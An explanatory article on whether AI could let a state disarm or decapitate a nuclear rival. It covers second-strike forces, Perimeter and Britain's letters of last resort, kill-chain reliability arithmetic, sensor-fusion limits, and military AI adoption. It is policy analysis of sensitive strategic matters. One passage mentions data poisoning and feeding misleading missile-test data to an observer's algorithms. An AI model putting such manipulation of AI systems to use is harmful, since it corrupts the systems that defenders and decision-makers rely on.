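# Practical limits on using AI to disarm a nuclear rival: military integration, testing and the risk of preemption

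## What is a decapitation strike, and why do some people think AI could make one work?

A decapitation strike is an attack on a rival's leaders and command system, meant to prevent an order to retaliate. It is one of several ways a state might try to strike a nuclear-armed rival first and escape retaliation. Military planners have thought about such attacks since the early Cold War, but no state has launched a nuclear first strike on a nuclear-armed rival. Most strategists think such a strike could not work against a large arsenal. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that it might, if one state's AI got far enough ahead of everyone else's.

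### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by making the likely penalty outweigh the gain. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack of its own. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if either the United States or the Soviet Union attacked, it could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. Strategists call this standoff mutual assured destruction. It depends less on the size of an arsenal than on how much of it would still be usable after an attack.

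Nine countries now have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*), and those weapons limit what stronger states can do to them. The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington has trouble getting either country to do what it wants (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025, *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*). Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, drew on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis to explain why in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on "the balance of nerves", meaning who cares more about the issue and who will run the greater risk of escalation.

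A state that could take away its rival's second strike would lift that ceiling.

### The forces that have to survive

Nuclear states base their weapons in a few different ways, and each has its own protection.

Silos are hardened underground launch tubes. An attacker has to land a warhead very close to be sure of destroying one. But a silo cannot move, and any rival with good satellites knows where it is, so Winter-Levy and Lalwani rate silo-based missiles as much more vulnerable than mobile ones. A state can try to save its silo missiles by firing them when sensors report an incoming attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This posture is called launch on warning, and its drawback is that a false alarm could start the war.

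Road-mobile launchers are large trucks that carry a missile and can fire it. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this is because the public would never have put up with nuclear weapons driving around. Crews can protect the launchers by parking under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and by making short moves at night or beneath heavy cloud.

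Submarines are the hardest targets to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, so the hunter must rely mostly on sound, in an ocean that grows noisier as shipping increases. The boats are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one could leave a large force intact. Britain relies on submarines alone to deliver its nuclear weapons, and is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council with a single type of delivery system, according to Forces News' *Peace from a position of strength*. Rear Admiral John Gower, who once oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, describes the arrangement in a paper on the country's nuclear command system, Gower (2019), *United Kingdom*. The navy has four missile submarines and has kept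 one on patrol without a break since 1969. The boat on patrol listens but does not transmit.

Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but crews can disperse them to other airfields in a crisis or take off on warning. Unlike a missile, a bomber can turn back after it takes off.

The United States has missile silos, submarines and bombers, a mix that strategists call the triad. Variety protects a nuclear force because a method for finding missile trucks in a forest doesn't help find submarines, and an attacker facing both has to deal with them in the same few minutes or hours.

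### Three routes to defeating retaliation

Lalwani groups the ways to defeat a second strike into three types: destroy the weapons, cut the chain of command that would fire them, or shoot down whatever is launched in retaliation.

A disarming strike is a first strike meant to destroy all, or nearly all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. An older name for it is a "splendid first strike". It is the extreme case of counterforce, the practice of aiming at an enemy's weapons and forces rather than its cities. AI would mostly improve the search for targets. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and machine learning is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. In most of the unclassified models, an attacker who has found the rough position of a mobile launcher bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so software that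 shrinks the area would also reduce the number of warheads needed. Faster analysis would speed up the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to confirming its destruction. At sea, AI might be able to pick out a submarine's faint traces from the readings of thousands of sensors. That technology could do harm even without an attack. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a rival able to locate submerged submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

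An attacker could also target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, centres and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. The American version has more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars, and fixed and mobile command posts. AI might help an attacker track the mobile command posts and, above all, break into networks, blind the early-warning system or delay orders. Winter-Levy considers the cyber route the most plausible way for AI to matter in this area, but also the hardest to assess. He suggests that its main use might be to give other forces time to hunt for the weapons. Some of NC3 is out of reach even if an attacker knows where it is. China, Russia and the United States have command bunkers at least 700 metres down in solid rock, which even a nuclear weapon dropped directly on top would probably not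 destroy.

Finally, missile defence means intercepting the missiles that survive the strike. The defender has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, work out where each is going and hit it. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys and predict trajectories, and it might design lighter and cheaper interceptors. The defender would still be at a cost disadvantage, since a decoy usually costs much less than the interceptor it wastes. Winter-Levy mentions a price of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, and says it could not stop Russia's.

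An attacker could combine several methods, destroying most of the weapons, delaying the order to fire the rest, and shooting down some of those launched. Strategists have long disagreed about whether stopping most of the weapons would be enough. American policy has long pursued damage limitation, which aims to reduce but not eliminate the harm an enemy's nuclear forces could do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic strategists reply that if even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the result would be a catastrophe that no sane leader would choose. AI could plausibly improve an attacker's odds a good deal and still leave them well short of what these strategists think a leader would need.

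### Why killing the leaders need not stop retaliation

A decapitation strike targets the people and systems that would order the use of a country's nuclear weapons, whereas a disarming strike targets the weapons themselves. Some authors use "decapitation" loosely for both; Winter-Levy and Lalwani, for example, speak of beheading a rival when they mean disarming it. The difference matters because decapitation looks much easier. A government is a smaller target than an arsenal, and if nobody can give the order to launch, the attacker might hope to ignore the rival's submarines.

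Nuclear states noticed this long ago and arranged matters so that the order could outlive the person who gives it.

In Britain only the prime minister can authorise a launch. Gower explains that in a crisis the prime minister may name nuclear deputies, who take over the decision if the prime minister is assassinated. The letters of last resort are for an attack that also kills the deputies and destroys much of the communications network. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each missile submarine, saying what to do if the British state has ceased to exist. Andy Burnham had four to write when he took office on 20 July 2026, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Какие письма пишут британские премьеры при вступлении в должность* (2026) noted. The letter stays in a safe on board. A commander who suspects the worst must complete a long series of checks before opening it, reportedly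 including whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.

Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* lists four orders the letters might contain: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or join the American or Australian forces if they still exist. The government will not confirm the list. Pashby's (2026) *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders* reports that in August 2026 the Cabinet Office admitted to holding information on the options but refused to release it, citing national security. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said he would have found it very difficult to agree to using a nuclear weapon, while James Callaghan, a former prime minister, said he would have done it if it had come to that. It is quite possible that some letters have told submarine crews to hold fire.

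This hardly matters for deterrence, because an attacker cannot read the letter in advance and has to allow for an order to retaliate. The attacker also cannot count on the submarine needing anything from Britain in order to launch. British missiles have no electronic locks that require a code from outside, and Gower infers that each boat sails with all the information it needs for a launch against a wide range of possible enemies. An attacker could destroy every command post in Britain and still face that one submarine, which by Gower's figures carries eight missiles and up to 40 warheads.

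The Soviet answer to the same problem was Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, treats the name as a slightly inaccurate label for a general approach to command. From the early 1970s, Soviet forces planned mainly to survive an attack and then retaliate, so they needed a command system that could also survive, with many channels of communication and reserve command posts. If the early-warning system detected an attack, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command". In the standard account, this gave duty officers in a deep bunker the power to order a launch later, if they had lost touch with the leadership and had evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

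The historical evidence suggests that the Soviet system Perimeter was not designed to fire by itself. The journalist David Hoffman, in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, says that the Soviets considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. On this account, Perimeter was meant to give leaders time to think. A leader who knows that retaliation will happen anyway has less reason to launch on a warning that may be false. Even so, people often describe Perimeter as an automatic doomsday machine, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that its designers meant it to trigger retaliation automatically.

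Sources disagree about whether a human still makes the last decision today. In September 2026 three outlets published documents on the expansion of a command bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) presented this as a revival. Podvig replies that Russia never switched the system off, and that although the upgrade is real, nothing suggests a change in the basic principles of Russian command. But Khodorkovsky (2026) reports in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* that one of Perimeter's developers says the modernised system can go ahead without the final human decision, once someone has activated it in the relevant mode. That is one person's claim about a very secret system, and Podvig's reading of the wider record seems safer. On either account, an attacker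 would have little assurance that a decapitation strike would prevent Russian retaliation.

Perimeter has a weakness that the British letters lack. It needs a bunker, a crew and some working links to the missiles, and a sufficiently thorough attack on NC3 might break all of these. Such an attack would have to do far more than kill a president and a general staff. An attacker who stops at the leaders is relying on nobody further down having both the means and the instructions to fire. To avoid that risk, the attacker has to go after the weapons as well, which makes the supposedly easy decapitation strike a disarming strike.

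### Striking first, for two different reasons

Writers on this subject often call any first strike "preemptive", but it is more useful to distinguish preemptive strikes from preventive ones. A state strikes preemptively when it believes an enemy attack is imminent, and preventively when it sees no imminent attack but wants to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

Early in the nuclear age, Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and the United States did not launch a preventive strike even during the few years when it was the only nuclear power. In Winter-Levy's account, its leaders thought the public would not tolerate such a strike, and they did not want another war or to be seen as the aggressor.

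If a state with a large lead in AI tried to disarm a rival, its attack would most likely be preventive, meaning that it would strike to exploit its advantage when no missiles were on their way. A rival that saw and understood the preparations would have grounds to believe that an attack was coming, and might preempt it by striking first.

### The claim for AI, and the reply

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest claims about what AI might do here. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and distinguishes two levels of advantage it could bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its adversaries in most ways, such as with cyberweapons or advanced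 drones, while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and could bring one state "complete dominance and control, leaving the fate of rivals subject to its will".

They list some routes to the monopoly: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, and a missile shield that works. The list is speculative, and they attach no probabilities to it. Their stronger argument is that a superintelligence would fast-track all future military innovation, including weapons that nobody has yet imagined. If that is right, showing that sonar cannot find submarines, or that netting can hide launchers from satellites, does not settle the question, because the leading state would quickly move on to the next idea. They compare the possible gap in power to that between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs.

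They expect the threat of a monopoly to frighten other states into preventive sabotage of the leader's AI projects, and they want to base a stable form of deterrence on that fear. They are not recommending a first strike. Goldstein and Salib, in a version of their article that LawAI carries, describe a dilemma in which very capable AI either leaves nuclear deterrence intact, so the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world", or undermines it, so everyone is in danger, whoever wins.

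Hendrycks and colleagues include AI-generated deception, a "fog of war machine", in their list of possible superweapons. The phrase also sums up the argument of Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson. As Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts, Geist argues that if AI improves deception, the state hiding its weapons benefits, and deterrence may hold.

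Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply to the monopoly claim partly on technical grounds. The defender can respond in many cheap ways, such as putting nets over roads, deploying dummy launchers, and driving its trucks faster to enlarge the area an attacker must cover. A state need not match its rival's AI to do any of this. They also argue that even if the AI could find the weapons, the state that owns it would still have to do three things before it could sensibly attack.

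The attacker has to build the AI into large military bureaucracies so that its forces can destroy the launchers the AI finds. Winter-Levy points out that states rarely absorb a technology as quickly as it appears, since doctrine and organisations have to change too. The attacker also has to test the result by rehearsing thousands of steps, with very little margin for error and no way to practise on the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system knew with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether he would believe it enough to launch hundreds of warheads. The attacker has to do all of this without provoking the rival into a preemptive response.

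The last two requirements conflict. Practicing against a rival's actual networks or submarines would give the best evidence that the plan works, but it would also look like the start of the attack. Rehearsing on models of the target is safer, but their accuracy is limited by what the attacker knows about systems that are among the rival's most closely guarded.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not claim that these limits are permanent, and they accept that very fast AI progress could change the calculation. In the interview, Winter-Levy says that how long institutions would lag behind the technology is "unknowable". The two discuss the three limits in little more than a sentence of their article and do not try to measure any of them.

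## What would have to go right, and how much error could the attacker afford?

Nobody has published a trustworthy figure for the chance that a disarming strike would work, but we can use simple arithmetic to work out how reliable each part of the attack would have to be. Even machines and crews that almost never fail would probably leave some of the rival's weapons intact.

### How small errors multiply

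The usual American list of the links in a kill chain is "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", the title of an Air Force Magazine article that Lin (2025) cites in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. For a missile truck hidden in a forest, a slightly different list of seven links is more useful. The attacker must detect a possible launcher, recognise it as real, locate it precisely and track it until a weapon arrives. The order and the position must reach a weapon in range, and the weapon must launch and fly properly and then destroy the target. If any link fails, the launcher survives. Assessment comes after the strike, so a mistake there does not save the launcher, but the attacker will not know which targets to strike again.

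Suppose that each of the seven links works 99% of the time, and that failures are independent, so one failure makes no other more likely. The chance that all seven work against a given target is then 0.99⁷, or 93.2%. If there are 100 targets, the chance of destroying them all is 0.932¹⁰⁰, which is under 0.1%, and on average about seven weapons survive.

Each link would have to work 99.9% of the time to give the attacker an even chance of destroying everything. For a 99% chance, each link could fail only about once in 70,000 attempts.

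AI would mostly help with the first four links, which involve sensing. If it made them perfect while the other three stayed at 99%, three weapons would still survive on average. The chance of complete success would be about 5%, more than 50 times higher than before but still too low to justify the risk to the attacker's country.

None of these figures is an estimate of a real attack. A silo is much easier to find than a 99% chance of finding it would suggest, and a submarine is much harder.

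Seven links is also a very short chain. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks the true number of steps runs into the thousands. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the attacker has to destroy several submarines at once, along with the road-mobile launchers, the bombers (some of them possibly in the air) and any hidden stores of spare weapons. Sensors, missiles and people all have to perform. Automating the human tasks doesn't remove those steps, because the hardware and software that replace people can also fail. If 1,000 indispensable steps each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time.

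Fearon accepts that not every step is indispensable, since an operation could tolerate some minor equipment failures. His main point is that nobody could reliably estimate the operation's chance of success, because nobody can try it first. Air traffic control is also very complex, but it runs every day, so its faults show up.

### Backups, and the faults they share

In theory, the attacker could nearly overcome this compounding risk of failure by making several attempts on each target. With three wholly independent attempts, each with a 93.2% chance of success, a given target would survive about three times in 10,000, and the chance of destroying all 100 would rise to 97%.

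A second warhead helps that much only if the attempts are independent, and for the most part they would not be. It helps if the first one malfunctions, but not if the launcher is somewhere else, because both warheads will go to the same wrong place. If the four sensing links each work 99% of the time and the attacker has only one set of sensors, even an unlimited supply of perfect warheads leaves about four launchers intact, and the chance of destroying every launcher stays below 2%.

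A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats many parts of a system at once. If such a fault has probability *c* and would ruin the attack even if everything else worked, the chance of success cannot exceed 1 − *c*, no matter how many backups the attacker has. For example, a 5% chance of such a fault limits the chance of success to at most 95%.

| Assumption | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
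|---|---|---|
| Seven links at 99%, one attempt | 6.8 | 0.09% |
| Perfect sensing, the other three links at 99% | 3.0 | 4.9% |
| Four sensing links at 99%, unlimited perfect warheads | 3.9 | 1.8% |
| Three independent attempts, each at 93.2% | 0.03 | 97% |
| The same, with a 5% chance of a shared fault | 5.0 | 92% |

The last row averages two very different outcomes. The attack has a 95% chance of going almost perfectly and a 5% chance of leaving the whole arsenal intact.

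This also exposes a weakness in the multiplication argument. The 0.09% figure assumes that failures strike each target independently. If the 6.8% failure rate came entirely from one fault that either ruined the attack on every target or did not occur, the chance of complete success would be 93.2%. So "each link works 99% of the time" is compatible with almost any chance of complete success from nearly zero to 93%, depending on how strongly the failures are correlated.

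AI probably makes it more likely that a single fault will cause many errors at once. If the attacker runs every satellite image through one model, and that model cannot recognise a launcher under a new kind of cover, it will miss every launcher that uses the cover. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists failures seen in civilian AI that could also occur in conflict, including poor training data and data poisoning, in which an adversary plants misleading examples for the system to learn from. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state that expects others to watch its missile tests could alter them so that an observer's missile-defence algorithms learn from misleading data.

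An attacker can reduce *c* by using different sensors, several AI models and separate teams, but the defender is trying to raise it. Some assumptions are also shared across the whole plan. If the attacker believes the rival has 100 launchers when it has 104, every backup plan may start from the same wrong number.

### Could a good enough computer see everything?

In October 1996 the head of the US Air Force, General Ronald Fogelman, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". As of the end of that period in 2025, specialists still disagreed about how well anyone can find missiles carried on trucks.

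Edward Geist thinks such predictions fail for reasons that better computers will not fix. His 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, is about sensor fusion, which combines readings from many sensors into one picture of where everything is. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the book, distinguishes two arguments.

One problem is bad data. Sensors break, informants lie, and the enemy plants false evidence. To decide which readings to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of which ones are unreliable. It can't get that theory entirely from the same readings, so collecting more data of doubtful quality may not help.

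The other comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks at noon and 20 again at one o'clock. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in one picture with those in the other, but standard algorithms can find the best match without trying them all. When three or more pictures must be reconciled at once, no known method for the general problem is fast in every case, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists. An attacker might therefore not get the answer in time to use it.

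Geist draws a very strong conclusion from such results. In Fearon's summary, Geist holds that we can be certain no AI will solve the sensor fusion problem that a disarming strike would have to overcome, and that even quantum computers might not help.

Lin admires the book but doubts that the task is hopeless, for two reasons. These complexity results describe the worst case, and the cases that come up in war may be much easier. Also, a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work than it would need to find the best one.

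There is a possible reply to each of these. The defender helps to choose the case and has every reason to make it a hard one, as cryptographers do when they create hard problems. But cryptographers can pick any numbers they like, while a missile truck has to stay on ground that will bear its weight and cannot jump 50 kilometres between photographs. An algorithm can exploit regularities like these, and nobody seems to have shown that real launchers and decoys can reproduce the worst case. The reply about approximation is stronger. A delivery company is happy with a route 5% longer than the shortest one, but an attacker whose map is 95% right may have missed five launchers out of 100.

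So the claim of certainty looks too strong. The complexity argument does show, though, that nobody can assume more computing power will always be enough.

The argument from bad data is stronger because it doesn't depend on how hard the calculation is. If a decoy produces exactly the same readings as a launcher, no person or AI can tell them apart from the data. Doing so would require a new sensor or a spy. Geist also expects AI to improve the decoys. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, reports his view that the techniques that might find a submarine are also the best tools for defeating the search. A state that builds a submarine-detecting algorithm can use it to learn what fools such algorithms.

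### Silos, trucks and submarines

*The New Era of Counterforce*, by the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017), makes the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable. It uses unclassified formulas to compare American missiles of 1985 with those of 2017. A submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80% chance in 2017. Their International Security policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the 2017 chance at about 90%, presumably because it assumes fewer missile malfunctions.

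Lieber and Press modelled attacks on 200 silos and on 100 moderately hard shelters for mobile missiles. With the land-based missiles of 1985 and two warheads for each target, 42 silos and eight shelters would survive. With the best missiles of 2017, and either a third warhead for each target or quick replacement of missiles that failed at launch, the expected number of survivors would be zero.

One reason for the change is that better accuracy has greatly reduced the risk of warheads aimed at the same silo interfering with each other. For decades, an attacker could not simply aim more warheads at each silo, because the explosion of one could destroy the next or throw it off course.

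Even when the expected number of surviving silos rounds to zero, some may survive. Three independent shots at 90% each will all fail against a given silo once in 1,000 times. Across 200 silos, that leaves 0.2 survivors on average and an 18% chance that at least one survives. Lieber and Press are careful about this and present their results as evidence of a trend. Their model leaves out the quality of the attacker's intelligence and the chance that the victim launches on warning. In effect, it assumes that the sensing links work, which is reasonable for a silo but much less so for anything that moves.

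They do argue that hiding is getting harder too. Sensors have become more varied and persistent, and data that once took days or weeks to arrive now arrives in moments. They also describe concealment as a "fail deadly" strategy, because if a rival discovers how to find the hidden weapons, an arsenal can go from very safe to completely exposed almost overnight, and its owner may not know. Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, goes further, arguing that sensors everywhere, combined with data analysis, are making it possible to detect retaliatory forces reliably, perhaps even mobile missiles and submarines.

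*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, tested part of this claim for mobile launchers. MacDonald designed constellations of radar satellites, ran many randomised simulations to see how often they would detect the launchers, and then modelled attacks on a large and a smaller nuclear power. Tracking the launchers would take at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

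The cost is probably the less durable obstacle. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe how far prices have fallen. An early French imaging satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms and cost $200 million, while a SkySat from the company Planet takes much sharper pictures, weighs 110 kilograms and costs less than $5 million. The price of launching a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. SkySats take ordinary photographs, which darkness and cloud can spoil, so they are only loosely comparable to MacDonald's radars. Still, a cost estimate from 2021 may already be too high.

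MacDonald's other finding matters more. Countermeasures that are cheap, or that states already have, would defeat the satellites even if someone paid for them.

Driving faster is one of the cheapest ways for a mobile launcher to evade attack. Half an hour after the attacker last saw it, a launcher that can do 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is about 2,830 square kilometres. Rivers, hills and a shortage of roads make both figures smaller. The area that the attacker has to search or bombard grows with the square of both the launcher's speed and the delay since the last sighting, so frequent satellite passes are valuable. Planet hopes to photograph a given place up to 30 times a day, or once every 48 minutes if the passes are evenly spaced.

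Netting over a road stops the attacker from tracking a launcher continuously. The attacker may see the launcher enter at one end, but then has to work out whether it has left and, if so, by which exit.

Decoys make it harder to identify the real launchers. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's software classifies each kind correctly 95% of the time. It will flag 95 launchers and 45 decoys as targets, and miss five launchers. The attacker can lower the threshold for classifying a vehicle as a launcher, which would miss fewer launchers but use more warheads on decoys. If the decoys were indistinguishable from launchers, the attacker would have to strike all 1,000 vehicles to be sure of hitting every launcher.

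Fearon adds that a commander can toss a coin, which costs nothing. If the commander privately uses a physical random process to choose which way to send a launcher, no AI can predict the choice beforehand, because it can't get the information it would need. It can still track where the launcher goes, but having studied the crew's habits no longer helps.

States do not always take such precautions. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, says that existing scholarship vastly underestimates how hard mobile launchers are to track because it implicitly assumes that crews will operate them badly. He is probably right that a competent state can do much better, but the assumption has some historical basis. During parts of the Cold War the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and at times it trailed every one that was deployed, according to the International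 Security brief. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. He cites work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that Moscow was slow to adapt. A nuclear power can therefore leave a serious weakness open for years, though in Winter-Levy's view even this one never gave Washington a disarming strike.

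Today's submarines are a harder target. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects those of the United States, Russia and China to remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. American submarines rely on the size of the open ocean to stay hidden. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they mostly stay near home in areas called bastions, where aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors can threaten any force hunting them. A state can install and maintain new sensors in its own waters much more easily than in a distant rival's, so Stefanick expects these sensors to help protect submarines sooner than they endanger them. The US Navy also has fewer nuclear-powered attack submarines available to hunt them, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

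Stefanick argues that no attacker could be highly confident of destroying a whole fleet, even though he assumes that satellites can see submarines in port and on the surface. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a study of detection technology that looks ahead to the 2050s, is more pessimistic about the longer run, warning in its subtitle that the task of keeping missile submarines undetected "may be insuperable".

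If submarines became easy to find in the ocean, a worried nuclear power would still have many options. For example, Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where an enemy's navy can't follow.

### How sure would a leader have to be?

A leader might attack despite some risk of failure if the potential gain were large enough, so it helps to work out how much risk a leader would accept.

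Let *p* be the chance that the attack succeeds and *V* the gain if it does. Let *D* be the damage from retaliation if it fails. Let *I* be the cost of the attack itself, which the attacker pays either way and which includes the moral and political cost of killing a great many people. Measured against leaving the rival alone, the attack is worth

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than (*D* + *I*)/(*V* + *D*), the break-even chance of success.

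If *I* is negligible, the break-even chance is 99% when retaliation would be 99 times as bad as victory would be good, and 90% when it would be only nine times as bad. If *I* is larger than *V*, the break-even chance is above 100%, so the attack is not worth making even if it is sure to work.

Lieber and Press argue that greater accuracy has made it possible to strike some nuclear targets with far fewer civilian deaths. That would lower *I* and remove one restraint on leaders. But *I* has little effect on the break-even chance when *D* is so large. If *D* is 99 times *V*, cutting *I* from half of *V* to zero lowers that chance only from 99.5% to 99%.

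A 99% break-even threshold is harder to reach because the leader has to count the chance that the advisers are wrong. Suppose the advisers put the chance of success at 99.5%. If the leader is 90% sure of their analysis, and would put the chance at 50% if it were wrong, the combined chance is about 95%, well below the threshold. Shared faults impose a similar limit, since a chance of common-cause failure above 1% would by itself rule out an attack. Nobody can measure that chance without attempting the operation.

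The formula assumes that a leader who holds back is safe. Crises are dangerous partly because a frightened leader may not believe that, and so may strike first with a lower chance of success. If the leader sees a chance *q* that the rival will inflict the damage *D* anyway, the break-even chance falls to ((1 − *q*)*D* + *I*)/(*V* + *D*). With *D* at 99 times *V* and *I* negligible, a 10% chance of attack lowers it from 99% to 89%, and a 50% chance lowers it to just under 50%.

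Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out an extreme case for companies or states racing to build artificial general intelligence. If a disaster would hit all the racers alike, whoever caused it, its harm counts equally against every option, so making it worse does not make anyone slow down. By contrast, a state can normally avoid nuclear retaliation by not attacking. Deterrence depends on leaders recognizing this, and a leader who believes that war is coming regardless no longer does.

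### Are seven survivors a failure?

The formula also treats success as all or nothing, which supporters of damage limitation reject.

Their opponents, who think in terms of assured destruction, hold that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. Gottemoeller notes that Britain and France sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences and never tried to match Russia's arsenal. Fearon points out that thousands of extra warheads do not help the United States to invade North Korea as long as the North can probably still hit back.

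The attack with seven links at 99% looks very different by the two standards. Judged by assured destruction it is close to worthless, since it fails to disarm the rival more than 99.9% of the time. Judged by damage limitation it destroys 93% of the weapons and might save tens of millions of lives. A missile shield that stopped each remaining missile four times out of five would, if seven were fired with one warhead each, have a 21% chance of stopping them all. (The count of survivors can mislead, though, because one missed submarine may carry more warheads than 100 trucks.)

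Both sides can accept these numbers. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the attack with. Losing seven cities is a catastrophe that the attacker brought on itself if the alternative was peace (*q* near zero), but a huge improvement if the alternative was losing 100 in a nuclear war that had already started (*q* near one). Lieber and Press mostly have wars in mind when they defend counterforce. The International Security brief argues that counterforce could discourage an enemy from escalating a conventional war, and could protect American forces, allies and territory if deterrence failed.

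A state has to build disarming forces in peacetime, when its rivals can see them and will respond by building more weapons or putting their own forces on higher alert. Its own leaders may also grow bolder. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* quotes Leonard Spector's observation that many American analysts hoped missile defences would give Washington more freedom of action against China. In *Counterforce Revisited*, Fetter and Glaser (2005) think that planning for damage limitation might be worth the dangers under a narrow set of conditions, against a small nuclear force, but that relying on it to support a more assertive foreign policy would make nuclear war more likely without good reason.

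The prospects also depend on the rival. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025), which introduces a set of articles on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, concludes that America's chances of achieving a damage-limitation capability are "poor and declining". That judgement concerns major powers, which have large and varied forces and the money to improve them. Small arsenals are more vulnerable. With the same seven links each at 99%, the chance of complete success is under 0.1% against 100 targets but 49% against ten. That is a serious risk for a state with ten weapons, though still far too low for an attacker who needed a 99% chance of success.

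## Why does it take a military so long to put AI to use?

To destroy a missile truck that an AI model has spotted in a satellite photograph, a military has to get the result to an officer with the right clearance, who must believe it, have the authority to act on it and have a weapon in range. All of this has to happen before the truck moves. Building this process has taken the American military years even for conventional war, where missing a target is seldom a catastrophe.

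Many people who have worked on the problem think the organisation matters more than the technology. For *AI and International Security*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and often heard that adoption would be the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared the military to a diner who sits down to "a bounteous feast" with a jaw wired shut. Another interviewee described "a visceral belief gap", meaning that leaders have the information but don't yet feel its force. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

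OpenAI sells AI to the Pentagon, so it has some interest in the idea that the technology is ready but the military can't absorb it. Danzig is unlikely to be promoting AI sales, though, since Shanahan quotes an earlier warning from him that complex and opaque new technologies will produce accidents and sabotage. The American record since 2017 also mostly supports his view.

### From a working model to a trusted capability

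Engineers need data first, and military data sits in many places under many owners. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began as an effort to have computers watch drone video instead of people. Its founding director, the retired Marine colonel Drew Cukor, recalled that before such tools existed, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many sensors used their own data formats, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places.

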